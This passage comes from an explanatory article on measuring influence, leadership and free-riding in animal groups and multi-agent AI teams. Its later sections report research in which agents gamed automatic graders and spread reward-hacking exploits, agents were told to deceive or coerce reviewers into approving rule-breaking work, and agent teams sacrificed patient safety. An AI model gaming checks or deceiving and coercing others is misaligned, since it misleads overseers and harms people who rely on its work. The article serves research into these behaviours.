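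The traits that best predicted leadership also changed with the length of the window. In 7-second windows, a pigeon's position relative to its neighbour predicted with 54.5% accuracy whether it led, compared with 51.5% for speed and acceleration (guessing would give 50%). In 60-second windows, speed and acceleration were more accurate, at 66.4% compared with 63.6% for position. All these graphs may be correct, since one bird can lead for a few seconds because it is in front, and a different bird can lead over a whole minute because it is fast.

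Finally, averaging can hide what the arrows show. Nagy and colleagues ranked nine birds by their average delay relative to the rest of the flock, from 0.14 seconds ahead to 0.20 seconds behind. The middle bird averaged 0.00, which a bird can do by leading half of the flock and following the other half, or by always turning at the same moment as everyone else. A ranking by a single number also can't contain loops, so it looks like a hierarchy even if the pairwise arrows form them. Researchers still use such averages, for example in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026). In AI teams, an average over a whole run can also hide influence that is strong but rare.

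### A matrix of possible gains and losses

Pieroth and colleagues build their graph for AI agents from expected rewards instead of delays. They start from $Q_j(s, a)$, the total reward above its long-run average that agent $j$ can expect after the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$. The "impact sample" of agent $i$ on agent $j$ is the gap between the best and the worst that $i$ could do for $j$ at that moment:

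$$U_{i \to j}(s, a) = \max_{a_i'} Q_j(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')) - \min_{a_i'} Q_j(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

The teammates' actions at that step, $a_{-i}$, stay fixed. When the toy team's crate is on the left, the team succeeds with probability 0.9 if the scout goes left and 0.1 if it goes right, so the scout's impact is 0.8. The carrier's impact is 1 because its choice decides the result, and the bystander's is 0.

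The total impact measurement averages these samples over everything the team does:

$$\text{TI}_{i \to j} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, U_{i \to j}(s, a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time the team spends in state $s$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$ there. The state impact measurement leaves out the sum over states and gives a separate matrix for each state, since an agent may matter a great deal in one situation and very little on average.

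An observer can estimate these numbers while the team runs, without rerunning the task. The algorithm uses the observed states, actions and rewards to learn an estimate of $Q_j$, and keeps a running average of the resulting impact samples. However, the agents must try every action at least occasionally, and the toy scout doesn't meet this requirement because it never goes to the wrong side.

Pieroth and colleagues prove that an error in the estimated rewards can at most double in the graph:

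$$\bigl|\text{TI}_{i \to j} - \widehat{\text{TI}}_{i \to j}\bigr| \le 2 \max_{s,a} \bigl|Q_j(s,a) - \hat{Q}_j(s,a)\bigr|$$

The hats mark estimates. If no estimate of $Q_j$ is off by more than 0.05, the maximum can be 0.05 too high and the minimum 0.05 too low, so the score is off by at most 0.1. For an agent with no influence, any error in the score makes it too high, because a maximum can't be smaller than a minimum. With errors this small, a threshold of 0.1 would remove every false arrow, along with some weak but real ones. But an observer rarely knows how large the biggest error is.

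The researchers tested the method on small random environments with five agents, where they could calculate the correct matrix and control which agents affected which. The estimates improved steadily with more data, though more slowly when the agents were still learning. The final errors were larger in teams with fewer real links, because the method has to reduce the scores of independent agents to zero. It is therefore least accurate about missing arrows, which are what someone looking for a free-rider needs to identify.

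They also used a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for each coin, and some coins belong to other agents. Agent 1 costs agent 2 or 3 two points whenever it takes one of their coins, and agent 2 does the same to agent 3. No one can inflict a penalty on agent 1. The estimated matrix had roughly this pattern:

| | On agent 1 | On agent 2 | On agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
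| Influence of agent 1 | high | high | high |
| Influence of agent 2 | low | high | high |
| Influence of agent 3 | low | low | high |

This matches the penalties, which the method had to learn from the rewards. Agent 1 has the most influence, but it isn't a leader in the ordinary sense. The other agents lose points when it takes their coins, but they don't follow it.

The impact sample also measures what an agent *could* do, even if it never does it. Suppose the toy bystander could block the carrier's path but never does. The team would succeed 90% of the time if the bystander stayed out of the way and never if it blocked the path, so the bystander's impact would be 0.9. It would then rank above the scout in the graph, despite doing nothing in every run.

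Pieroth and colleagues suggest that users can rescale each row of the matrix to add up to 1, to show how an agent's influence divides among its teammates. This works for the coin game but not for a team with a shared reward, where all the entries in a row are equal. After rescaling, the scout and the carrier both have rows of one third, one third, one third. The bystander's row is all zeros and can't be rescaled, but if estimation errors turned each zero into 0.01, its rescaled row would be the same as theirs.

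### When the follower outranks the leader

In the original toy team, the carrier follows the scout, but the carrier's impact on the team's result is 1 and the scout's is 0.8. A graph of effects on the outcome therefore ranks the follower above the leader.

This happens because some influence is lost at each step. If a line of carriers passes on the scout's signal and each copies the one before it with probability 0.9, the scout's impact with $k$ carriers is $0.8^k$, which is about 0.51 for three carriers and 0.11 for ten. With a threshold of 0.5, the scout would disappear from the graph at four carriers, although every carrier's move still depends on the scout's.

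A graph of influence on behaviour avoids this problem, since it gives the scout an arrow to the carrier and the carrier no arrow back. Whether that makes the scout a leader depends on what the word means. Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*, define leadership broadly as an individual's asymmetric potential to affect where group members go. They then distinguish several types:

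- Structural leaders have a position in the group that lets them influence others, directly or through a chain.
- Informed leaders know something that others don't, such as where to find food, and act on it.
- Target-driven leaders are informed leaders that deliberately steer the group to a goal, which it would not reach without them.

A sheepdog is a target-driven leader, even though it runs behind the sheep. An animal can also be both a leader and a follower. Garland and colleagues give the example of a caribou that leads her calf while a dominant male influences her movements. They add that the male is certainly influential but perhaps should not count as a leader of the herd's migration. Leadership also varies with timescale. Older caribou may guide the whole migration, while nursing mothers decide on detours to better grazing.

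An arrow from the scout to the carrier is evidence only of structural leadership. Garland and colleagues warn that informed leadership may be impossible to infer accurately without further knowledge of the system. For an AI team, an experimenter can get this knowledge by changing what an agent observes. If the scout in the toy example could no longer see the crate and had to guess, the carrier would still copy it 90% of the time, so the arrow would stay just as thick, but the team's success rate would drop to 50%. The drop would show that the scout's influence had been useful because of its information.

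Pigeon research suggests that a bird can lead without knowing the way better than its followers. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* reports a simulation in which a difference in speed was enough to make one bird lead another. In *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016) tested the role of knowledge directly by forming flocks in which half the birds had flown home from a site several times and half had never flown from it. The experienced birds did not cluster at the top of the leadership hierarchy.

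An agent may also influence one kind of decision but not another. *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence* found that meerkats with more influence over their group's direction tended to have more influence over its speed, but with substantial variation. In an AI team, one agent might similarly determine where the others go and another when they go. A single arrow in the graph would not distinguish these two kinds of influence.

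### Removing a leader together with its followers

Gonzalez (2025), in *Influence Based Reward Shaping in Multiagent Systems*, needed to give leaders credit in order to train them. Four drones had to guide four ground rovers to points of interest in the corners of a map. The rovers followed fixed rules, and the team's reward depended only on how close the rovers got to the points.

With an ordinary difference reward, which doesn't rerun the task, deleting a drone leaves the rovers' recorded paths the same, so every drone scores 0 regardless of how well it guides. Gonzalez instead removes each leader together with the agents it influenced:

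$$D_i^{\text{indirect}} = G(z) - G(z_{-F_i} \cup c_{F_i})$$

$G$ is the team's reward, $z$ is the record of the run, $F_i$ is the set of agent $i$ and all the agents it influenced, and $c_{F_i}$ is whatever replaces them. A drone that leads a rover to a point now gets credit for that point. In five trials, only this reward reliably brought the team close to the maximum score of 4. Training every drone on the team's reward worked less well, and the ordinary difference reward did particularly badly.

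The method gives the leader all the credit for its followers' results instead of dividing it between them. Gonzalez notes that in a long chain of influence, this could amount to giving every agent the whole team's reward, and suggests reducing the credit with each link.

A bigger problem for an observer is that someone must already know who influenced whom. Gonzalez counts a rover as influenced if it is close to the drone. By that rule, a bystander in the toy example that walked beside the carrier would get full credit for what the carrier achieved.

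Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025), in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, looked for a replacement for the distance rule. They trained a drone that could see the target and a rover that could see the drone but not the target, and then froze the drone at its starting point. In 50 runs with different target positions, the drone always guided the rover to the target when it could move. When the drone was frozen, the rover stayed near the start and moved back and forth between four positions.

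This intervention shows that the rover depended on the drone, which the distance between them could not show. The test is simple, though, because the researchers had trained this pair to lead and follow, and they tried only one replacement action. They propose using Jaques and colleagues' measure to compare several alternative actions, and counting an agent as influenced if its action probabilities change by more than a threshold. Because influence can be harmful, they would credit a leader only when its influence improves the team's result.

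### Looking for free-riders

In Pina and colleagues' warehouse simulation, two robots had to carry each box together. After ordinary training, one of the four robots carried almost no boxes, and some moved much less than the others. Rewarding only the robots that were carrying a box corrected this.

*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) extends this to other tasks. Each agent keeps its reward if its observations count as a cause of that reward, and otherwise receives zero. In a game where at least two of four predators must catch a prey together, a predator receives the reward only if it could see a prey just before the catch. Other rules cover a tree-cutting game and *StarCraft* battles. Agents trained with these rules did better than agents given ordinary independent training, especially in the tree-cutting game.

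However, a predator that watched the prey without helping to catch it would keep its reward, while one that drove the prey towards its teammates and then lost sight of it would get nothing. In the toy team, rewarding only the agent at the crate would deny a reward to the scout as well as the bystander.

Pina and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the links between observations and reward from recorded episodes in which the team succeeded. They compared its answers with those of the hand-written rules:

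| Task | Agrees with the rule | Link where the rule finds none | No link where the rule finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Tree cutting | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, 5 against 5 | 87% | 12% | 1% |

Most of the errors are false links, where the network finds a link for an agent that the rule labels lazy. Pina and colleagues say this does little harm in training, because the agent receives the normal team reward. But false links are the worse kind of error for an observer looking for free-riders, because they hide lazy agents.

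The 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule found a link. A network that always predicted a link could have scored as much as 71% on the same data. But the real network's predictions changed the agents' training, which constant predictions would not have done. In versions of the tasks with rarer rewards, agents trained with its predictions shared the work more evenly. In the larger *StarCraft* battle, all five units fired at the enemy, compared with two after ordinary training. So the network probably detected some real differences between the agents.

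*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on "external states", roughly the parts of the environment outside the agents, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each task. A learned model of the environment estimates these effects, and agents earn extra rewards for having them. The method achieved state-of-the-art results in *StarCraft* and football tasks with rare rewards.

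But an agent can affect the environment without contributing to the team. A warehouse robot that knocked boxes off the shelves would not count as lazy under this definition. The toy scout affects the crate only through the carrier, so it would look lazy if the calculation covered only direct effects.

Standing still doesn't prove free-riding either. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* notes that an animal can influence its group by refusing to move, which keeps the others from moving. Unequal effort also occurs in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when one model planned and monitored the work and another carried it out, one of the two could come to dominate.

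### The backup scout

Even a correct score of 0 can be misleading. Suppose the toy team gets a backup scout that, like the main scout, sees the crate and goes to the crate's side. The carrier follows the backup only if the main scout stays still. If both scouts stay still, the carrier picks a side at random.

If the main scout stands still, the carrier follows the backup and the team still succeeds in 90% of runs. If the backup stands still, the carrier follows the main scout as usual. A test that removes one agent at a time therefore gives both scouts a score of 0, the same as the bystander. Removing all three as free-riders based on these scores would reduce the success rate to 50%.

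Other measures produce different results. In the table, removing a scout means making it stand still, and removing the carrier means making it move at random.

| Agent | Success lost if removed alone | Shapley value | Impact of Pieroth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scout | 0 | 0.067 | 0.8 |
| Backup scout | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Carrier | 0.4 | 0.267 | 1 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values divide the 0.4 that the team gains when the carrier has at least one scout to follow. The carrier and the two scouts can join the team in six orders. The main scout adds the 0.4 in only one of them, when it joins after the carrier and before the backup, so its value is 0.4/6, or about 0.067. The backup has the same value because it adds the 0.4 only when it joins after the carrier and before the main scout. In the other four orders, the carrier joins after at least one scout and adds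 the 0.4, so its value is about 0.267.

Shapley values therefore distinguish the scouts from the bystander, but the difference shrinks quickly as a team adds backups. With $m$ interchangeable scouts, each has a value of $0.4/(m(m+1))$. For ten scouts that is about 0.004, and an observer estimating the values from a sample of runs could easily mistake it for 0.

The impact measure identifies the main scout because it is based on what would happen if that scout went to the wrong side. The carrier would follow, since the carrier checks the backup only when the main scout stays still. For the same reason, the backup's impact is 0 as long as the main scout always moves. If the main scout stood still in 1% of runs, the backup's impact would be 0.8 in those runs but would average only 0.008 across all runs, which is below most thresholds.

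### Partial responsibility for backups

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure designed for cases where several causes could each have been enough. They begin with an election that one candidate wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would make no difference, yet it would be strange to say that none of the voters caused the victory. Their solution is to count the smallest number of other changes, $N$, that would make the outcome depend on the agent in question. The agent's degree of responsibility is then

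$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

or 0 if the agent is not a cause at all. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more vote could change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1.

Suppose both scouts went to the crate's side and the carrier copied the main scout. Each scout's only alternative was to stay still, and the carrier would have guessed wrong if neither had moved. If the model records only whether each scout moved, success would depend on the main scout after one other change, the backup staying still. The main scout's responsibility is therefore 1/2. The backup's is also 1/2, and the bystander's is 0.

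The answer changes if the model also records which scout the carrier followed. Chockler and Halpern show this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only the throws, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1. Suzy's stays at 1/2, however, if the analyst assumes Billy's aim is perfect and so rules out cases in which he throws and misses.

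The scouts have the same causal structure as the two children. In the more detailed model, the backup's responsibility for the team's success is 0, the same as the bystander's. This seems right for this run, since the carrier never used the backup's signal. But the backup is valuable because the main scout might fail in other runs.

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, degree of blame, can take such possibilities into account. It is an agent's expected responsibility, given what the agent knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If we apply the same calculation to credit, a backup scout that isn't sure whether the main scout will move gets some credit for going to the crate.

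Low responsibility can be a sign of good design. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults, because no single component should be critical. Their formula also seems to match how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants rated how responsible each player was for a group's result. The formula predicted their ratings better than a test of whether the result would have changed without that player.

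### Evidence to put beside the graph

An observer should call an agent a leader only if the graph has an arrow showing that the agent influences a teammate's behaviour, preferably based on an experiment that forces the agent to act differently. The agent that takes its teammates' coins in the coin game would also need to pass this test. The observer should then rerun the task with the leader's action changed and let the followers respond. If the team's result gets worse, the leader's influence was helpful. To find out whether the agent leads because it knows something, the observer can hide that information from it, as with the scout that can't see the crate.

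An observer can call an agent a follower only after seeing it go along with a teammate's unusual move. Otherwise, both agents may be responding to the same thing. An agent's rank in a graph of effects on the outcome doesn't settle whether it is a follower, since the carrier in the toy example ranks first and still follows. The label should also name the teammate and the kind of decision, because an agent that follows one teammate may lead another.

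Free-riding is the hardest label to support, because it requires evidence that an agent contributes nothing in any relevant situation. An observer should try more than one replacement action, since the main scout's influence shows when it is sent the wrong way but not when it is made to stand still. Removing agents in groups can uncover backups, but a team of ten has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the value of an agent with two backups may show only when all three are missing. If the team's designers can say which agents are meant to be backups, the observer can test those groups first. Heuillet and colleagues removed the idle apple-gatherer without any loss of reward, but they would have seen the same result for a backup that the team happened not to need.

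## How is influence measured in teams of language-model agents?

The toy scout can go left or right, so its actual move has only one alternative. Language-model agents act by writing text, such as a plan, a piece of code or a message to a teammate. Jaques and colleagues averaged over every action an agent might have taken, but that can't be done for every text an agent might have written. The experimenter has to pick a replacement, and the choice affects the answer, as it did with random and idle stand-ins. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, swap the model behind each component of a system to learn which components are worth upgrading. Other researchers rewrite a message, block it, or change the instructions of the agent that writes it.

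Reruns also differ by chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so the same team may give two different answers to the same question. If an observer changes one message and the answer changes, the difference may be due to chance rather than the message. Triantafyllou and colleagues could replay their grid world, which included a language-model planner, with the original noise, but most users of language models have no record of that noise.

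Finally, changing one message can alter everything after it, because teammates quote it, argue with it and build on it. In some teams an agent also decides who acts next, so the changed run may involve different agents, or the same agents in a different order, than the original run. An observer can then no longer compare the two runs step by step.

### Rewriting one agent's output

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a team by how much the team's final answer changes when one agent's output changes. It first runs the team on a sample query and records every output. For each recorded output, it then has a language model write a replacement that is as different as possible from the original but still a valid response to the same input. The team runs again from that point, with all earlier outputs kept as recorded.

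To compare texts, they convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An agent's score is

$$0.6\,(F - kA) + 0.4\,W$$

where $F$ is the distance between the two final answers, $A$ is the distance between the agent's original output and its replacement, and $W$ is the change in which agents acted and in what order. The factor $k$ is the share of the team's steps that had not yet finished when the replacement was made, including the agent's own. If an agent acts several times, it keeps its highest score.

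Subtracting $kA$ is meant to stop an agent from scoring highly just because its replacement was unusually different. But $k$ is larger for agents that act early, which lowers their scores. Suppose four agents work in a fixed chain, and each replacement changes its agent's output by 0.5 and the final answer by 0.5. All four have the same effect on the answer, yet their scores from first to last are 0, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.225. Giloni and colleagues found that late agents in chains tend to rank as more influential, whichever method they used. This is plausible because the last agent writes the final answer, but CAIR's formula would produce some of this pattern even if all the agents had equal effects.

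The score also includes chance differences between runs, because it compares only one original run with one altered run. It measures how much the answer changes, not whether it gets better or worse, so rewording an answer can produce a much higher score than getting a single digit wrong.

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 small teams with 230 functions in total. Nobody knows the correct influence ranking for such teams, so they built a reference. They ran each function 150 times unaltered, trained a model to predict the final answer from what each agent had added, and used Shapley values to measure how much the predictions relied on each agent. CAIR picked the same top agent as the reference for 76% of queries, compared with 49% for the better of two rankings based only on how the agents were connected. CAIR reproduced the whole reference ranking for 29% of queries. In simple chains,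 the better connection-based ranking matched the reference's top agent more often than CAIR did (48% against 35%).

Because the reference comes from unaltered runs, it measures association, so agreement with it is limited evidence that CAIR measures causal influence.

In a more informative, practical test, Giloni and colleagues checked only the top-ranked half of the agents for toxic output, because checking every agent slows a team down. This cut running time by 28%, although checking any half would save time. The share of non-toxic outputs fell by 4.8% with CAIR's ranking and by 11.1% with the reference ranking.

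Measuring influence with CAIR is slow because a run of $J$ steps needs about $J(J+1)/2$ steps of computation. A 13-step run took 24 minutes to analyse, and Giloni and colleagues estimate that 15 queries of 70 steps each would take about a week. They therefore predict influence for a new query, rather than measure it, by reusing the ranking from the most similar sample query.

### Blocking one message channel

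An experimenter who blocks a message doesn't have to write a replacement. *Agent That Matters* reports that telling a model to ignore a teammate is not a faithful substitute for removing that teammate, and that it uses many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The paper also found that in teams with a hierarchy, removing one agent at a time gives results close to Shapley values.

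Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, block one channel at a time, so that one agent no longer receives another's output. The agents, their prompts, the model settings and all other channels stay the same. For a channel $e$ in a communication graph $G$, the effect on the outcome is

$$\Delta_e = Q(G) - Q(G \setminus e)$$

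where $Q$ is the team's average score on a question over five runs. Li and colleagues call this measure "Granger-style", but unlike a Granger test on logs, it comes from an intervention.

They also measure how much the five final answers vary by grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all five agree and highest if all five differ. A channel's score is 0.8 times its effect on the outcome plus 0.2 times the rise in entropy (scaled to run from 0 to 1) when the channel is blocked. Negative values of either part count as zero.

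Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs with and without the channel use independent random draws. Suppose a team answers a question correctly 80% of the time and a particular channel makes no difference. The two averages will still differ in most cases. The channel will appear helpful about 34% of the time, and because negative values count as zero, its average effect will be about 0.10 instead of 0. The problem is smaller for questions that the team almost always gets right or wrong.

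Li and colleagues trained a small network on scores from 40 questions per benchmark to predict which channels and agents a team can do without. Some of the errors in single scores should average out in training. They then used the network to remove a quarter of the channels and a fifth of the agents from teams designed by four programs, and tested the teams on six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Token use fell by 20% to 26%, and average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

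The drop in token use is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of program and benchmark, while accuracy rose in 16, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. Some of the gains are also tiny, such as an improvement of 1.09 points on the 153-question general-knowledge benchmark, which is less than two questions.

When Li and colleagues kept all the agents but removed three quarters of the channels, average accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 89.6% for the full teams. A single copy of the same model, answering several times and taking the most common answer, scored 88.8%. Because the teams gained so little from working together, blocking their messages could not do much harm, and the result does not show that most channels carried nothing useful.

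Testing one channel at a time can also miss channels that back each other up, just as removing one scout at a time missed scouts that did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test combinations of channels when calculating the scores, though they do test the reduced teams as a whole.

### Repairing one error

Someone debugging a failed run may want to know whether an early mistake caused a later one. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph of such links, in which the nodes are types of error, such as "formatting error" or "poor information retrieval", rather than agents.

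They start with two collections of runs, 148 in one and 393 in the other, in which annotators or language models have marked the errors. From these logs they select pairs of error types where A usually comes before B, and B is more common in runs that contain A. A hard task could produce both errors, so they test the most promising pairs by intervention:

1. A language model rewrites the faulty step to remove error A.
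2. A second model checks that A has gone.
3. The agents continue from the repaired step, but every tool, such as a search engine, returns what it returned in the original run.
4. Another model judges whether error B still occurs.

Holding the tool outputs fixed removes one source of chance differences, but it also makes the test miss influence that passes through those outputs. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong company and later reports the wrong revenue. The repair corrects the search query but keeps the original results, which are about the wrong company, so the later error may well remain. The test would then show little or no influence, even though a better search would have prevented the error. Hou and colleagues describe their measure as a controlled direct effect, which covers only the influence that passes through the agents' reasoning.

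The formula for the effect has another weakness. It is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \text{average of } \bigl(X_B - X_B^{\text{cf}}\bigr)$$

where $X_B$ is 1 if B occurred in the original run, and $X_B^{\text{cf}}$ is 1 if it occurs after the repair. Hou and colleagues test only runs in which B did occur, so $X_B$ is always 1 and the effect is simply the share of repaired runs in which B disappears. It can never be negative. If B would disappear from 30% of replays by chance, a repair that made no difference would still have an effect of 0.3. Replaying the same runs without a repair, and subtracting the result, would correct for this.

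One link that passed the test runs from formatting errors to failures in handling context. Another runs from a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action to ending the task too early. To turn these links into an influence graph of the team, an observer would still need to look up which agent made each error.

Hou and colleagues also gave the graph to language models that search failed runs for errors. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. On one set of runs, F1 rose from 25.8 to 37.2 for GPT-oss-120B but fell from 37.1 to 30.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models improved. The researchers also tested two models on runs they had not used to build the graph, and both improved.

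The detection results don't show that the links are causal, because the graph used also contained links that had only appeared in the logs. For four of five openly available models, detection worked better with this graph than with the tested links alone.

### Telling an agent to persuade, deceive or threaten

Researchers can also avoid having to choose a replacement message by changing an agent's instructions and letting it write its own messages. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study pairs of agents. In three of its five test settings, one agent asks another to approve something that breaks the rules: a proposal that conflicts with a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its planned methods. In some runs, the researchers tell the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. They keep the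 models, documents and request the same across runs and measure how often the second agent approves.

The effect of instructing an agent to influence others is separate from the effect of its attempt to do so. The effect of the instruction is the difference in approval between all runs with it and all runs without it. This difference is causal because the researchers decide which runs get the instruction. The effect of an attempt is harder to measure because the agents decide whether to obey. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. If Smith and colleagues keep only the runs in which an agent made the attempt and followed the experiment's rules, the models and situations in those runs may differ from those in the other runs.

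They therefore also calculate a third figure, which uses the prompt like a lottery that makes some agents more likely to try:

$$\frac{\text{change in approval caused by the prompt}}{\text{change in the share of agents that attempt influence}}$$

If the prompt raises approval by 6 percentage points and makes 60% of agents try when none would have tried otherwise, the average effect of trying among those agents is 10 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The estimate is correct only if the prompt has no effect on approval except through the attempt. The table shows the increase in approval, in percentage points, over the three review settings.

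| Instruction | Effect of the prompt | Difference in runs with an attempt | Complier average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 9.5 |

For coercion, the figure for runs in which the agent attempted it is more than twice the effect of the prompt. Refusals explain part of the gap, but the complier estimate suggests that looking only at runs with an attempt also exaggerates the effect. An agent that refuses to threaten may still argue harder because of the prompt, which would break the assumption behind the complier estimate. After allowing for this, Smith and colleagues estimate the effect at about 6 points for coercion and about 36 for deception.

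Even the effect of the prompt combines influence with extra chances for approval. Runs without the instruction end at the reviewer's first decision, whereas an agent with the instruction can continue after a rejection, giving the reviewer up to four chances to approve. If each chance independently had a 10% probability of approval, four chances would raise the approval rate to 34% without any skilful argument. Real decisions within one conversation are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the problem. Stopping both groups at the same point would avoid the problem.

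The instructions also don't isolate one kind of influence. Agents told to persuade honestly made false claims in 57% of runs, and those runs accounted for 62% of the approvals. Threats nearly always came with arguments. Reviewers that approved after a threat never gave it as their reason, while those that rejected the request named the coercion 80% of the time. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a model's decision, but another comparison also suggests that the threats had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in the review settings, and it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98% of runs. However, the two models may also differ in how well they argue.

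In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time. An agent told to persuade got its preferred time in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but another 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting. Its average result therefore barely changed, even though it had a large influence on the other agent's behaviour.

### How cheating spreads through a group

Measuring influence between pairs of agents may miss what happens when many agents read one another's work. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37 of them, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and in 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

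The speed suggests copying, but the agents also faced the same grader and competitive pressure, which could have led several of them to the same trick independently. Selection can also mislead an observer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board's readers may already have been more inclined to cheat than other agents.

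To rule out such explanations, an experimenter has to control what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in most of 17 experiments, which used 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, but agents could report the test as faulty.

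7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures appear to come from teams of live agents, where Vaid did not choose who saw a cheat. If some problems are easier to cheat on than others, agents facing them will both see more cheating and do more of it.

The next table shows comparisons in which Vaid set what the agents saw. The first three rows are for different OpenAI models, and the last two are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

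| Change | Cheating without the change | Cheating with the change |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat added, GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat added, GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Honest teammate's warning in the chat, cheat not marked as accepted | 64% | 21% |

Seeing an accepted cheat therefore causes more cheating. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase is 52 percentage points. This is smaller than the 90-point gap between 94% and 4%, but the two comparisons differ in other ways besides who chose whether an agent saw the cheat. The effect also depends on which agent sees the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

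It is less clear that the *teammate* is the source of the influence. In one experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In another, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, even though they had no example to copy. An influence graph with an arrow from the first cheater to its imitators would leave out the automatic check that marked the cheat as accepted.

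Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is observational, because every agent except the planted one decided for itself whether to cheat.

Such a gap can arise without any influence. Suppose half the networks have a tempting problem, on which each agent cheats with probability 0.45, and the other half have a problem on which each agent cheats with probability 0.01. No agent pays attention to its neighbours. On the tempting problem, 97% of agents will have at least one cheating neighbour, and 6% will on the other. Across all the networks, about 42% of agents with a cheating neighbour will cheat, compared with about 2% of agents without one.

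This example is invented, and Vaid's other experiments make it very unlikely that the real agents ignored one another. Cheating in the networks also rose each round, from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Fixed differences between problems would not explain that rise, but some of it may have come from agents watching honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did after seeing an empty record.

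Vaid chose which networks contained honest agents that posted warnings. After three rounds, cheating reached 12% in those networks and 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. Because Vaid set this condition, the difference is better evidence of influence than the gap between 44% and 2%.

### Why teams check less than a single agent

A team's behavior sometimes results from how it divides its work rather than from what one agent does to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible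 to meet both targets.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The researchers chose each set-up and ran it about 30 times per model, so these gaps are effects of working as a team.

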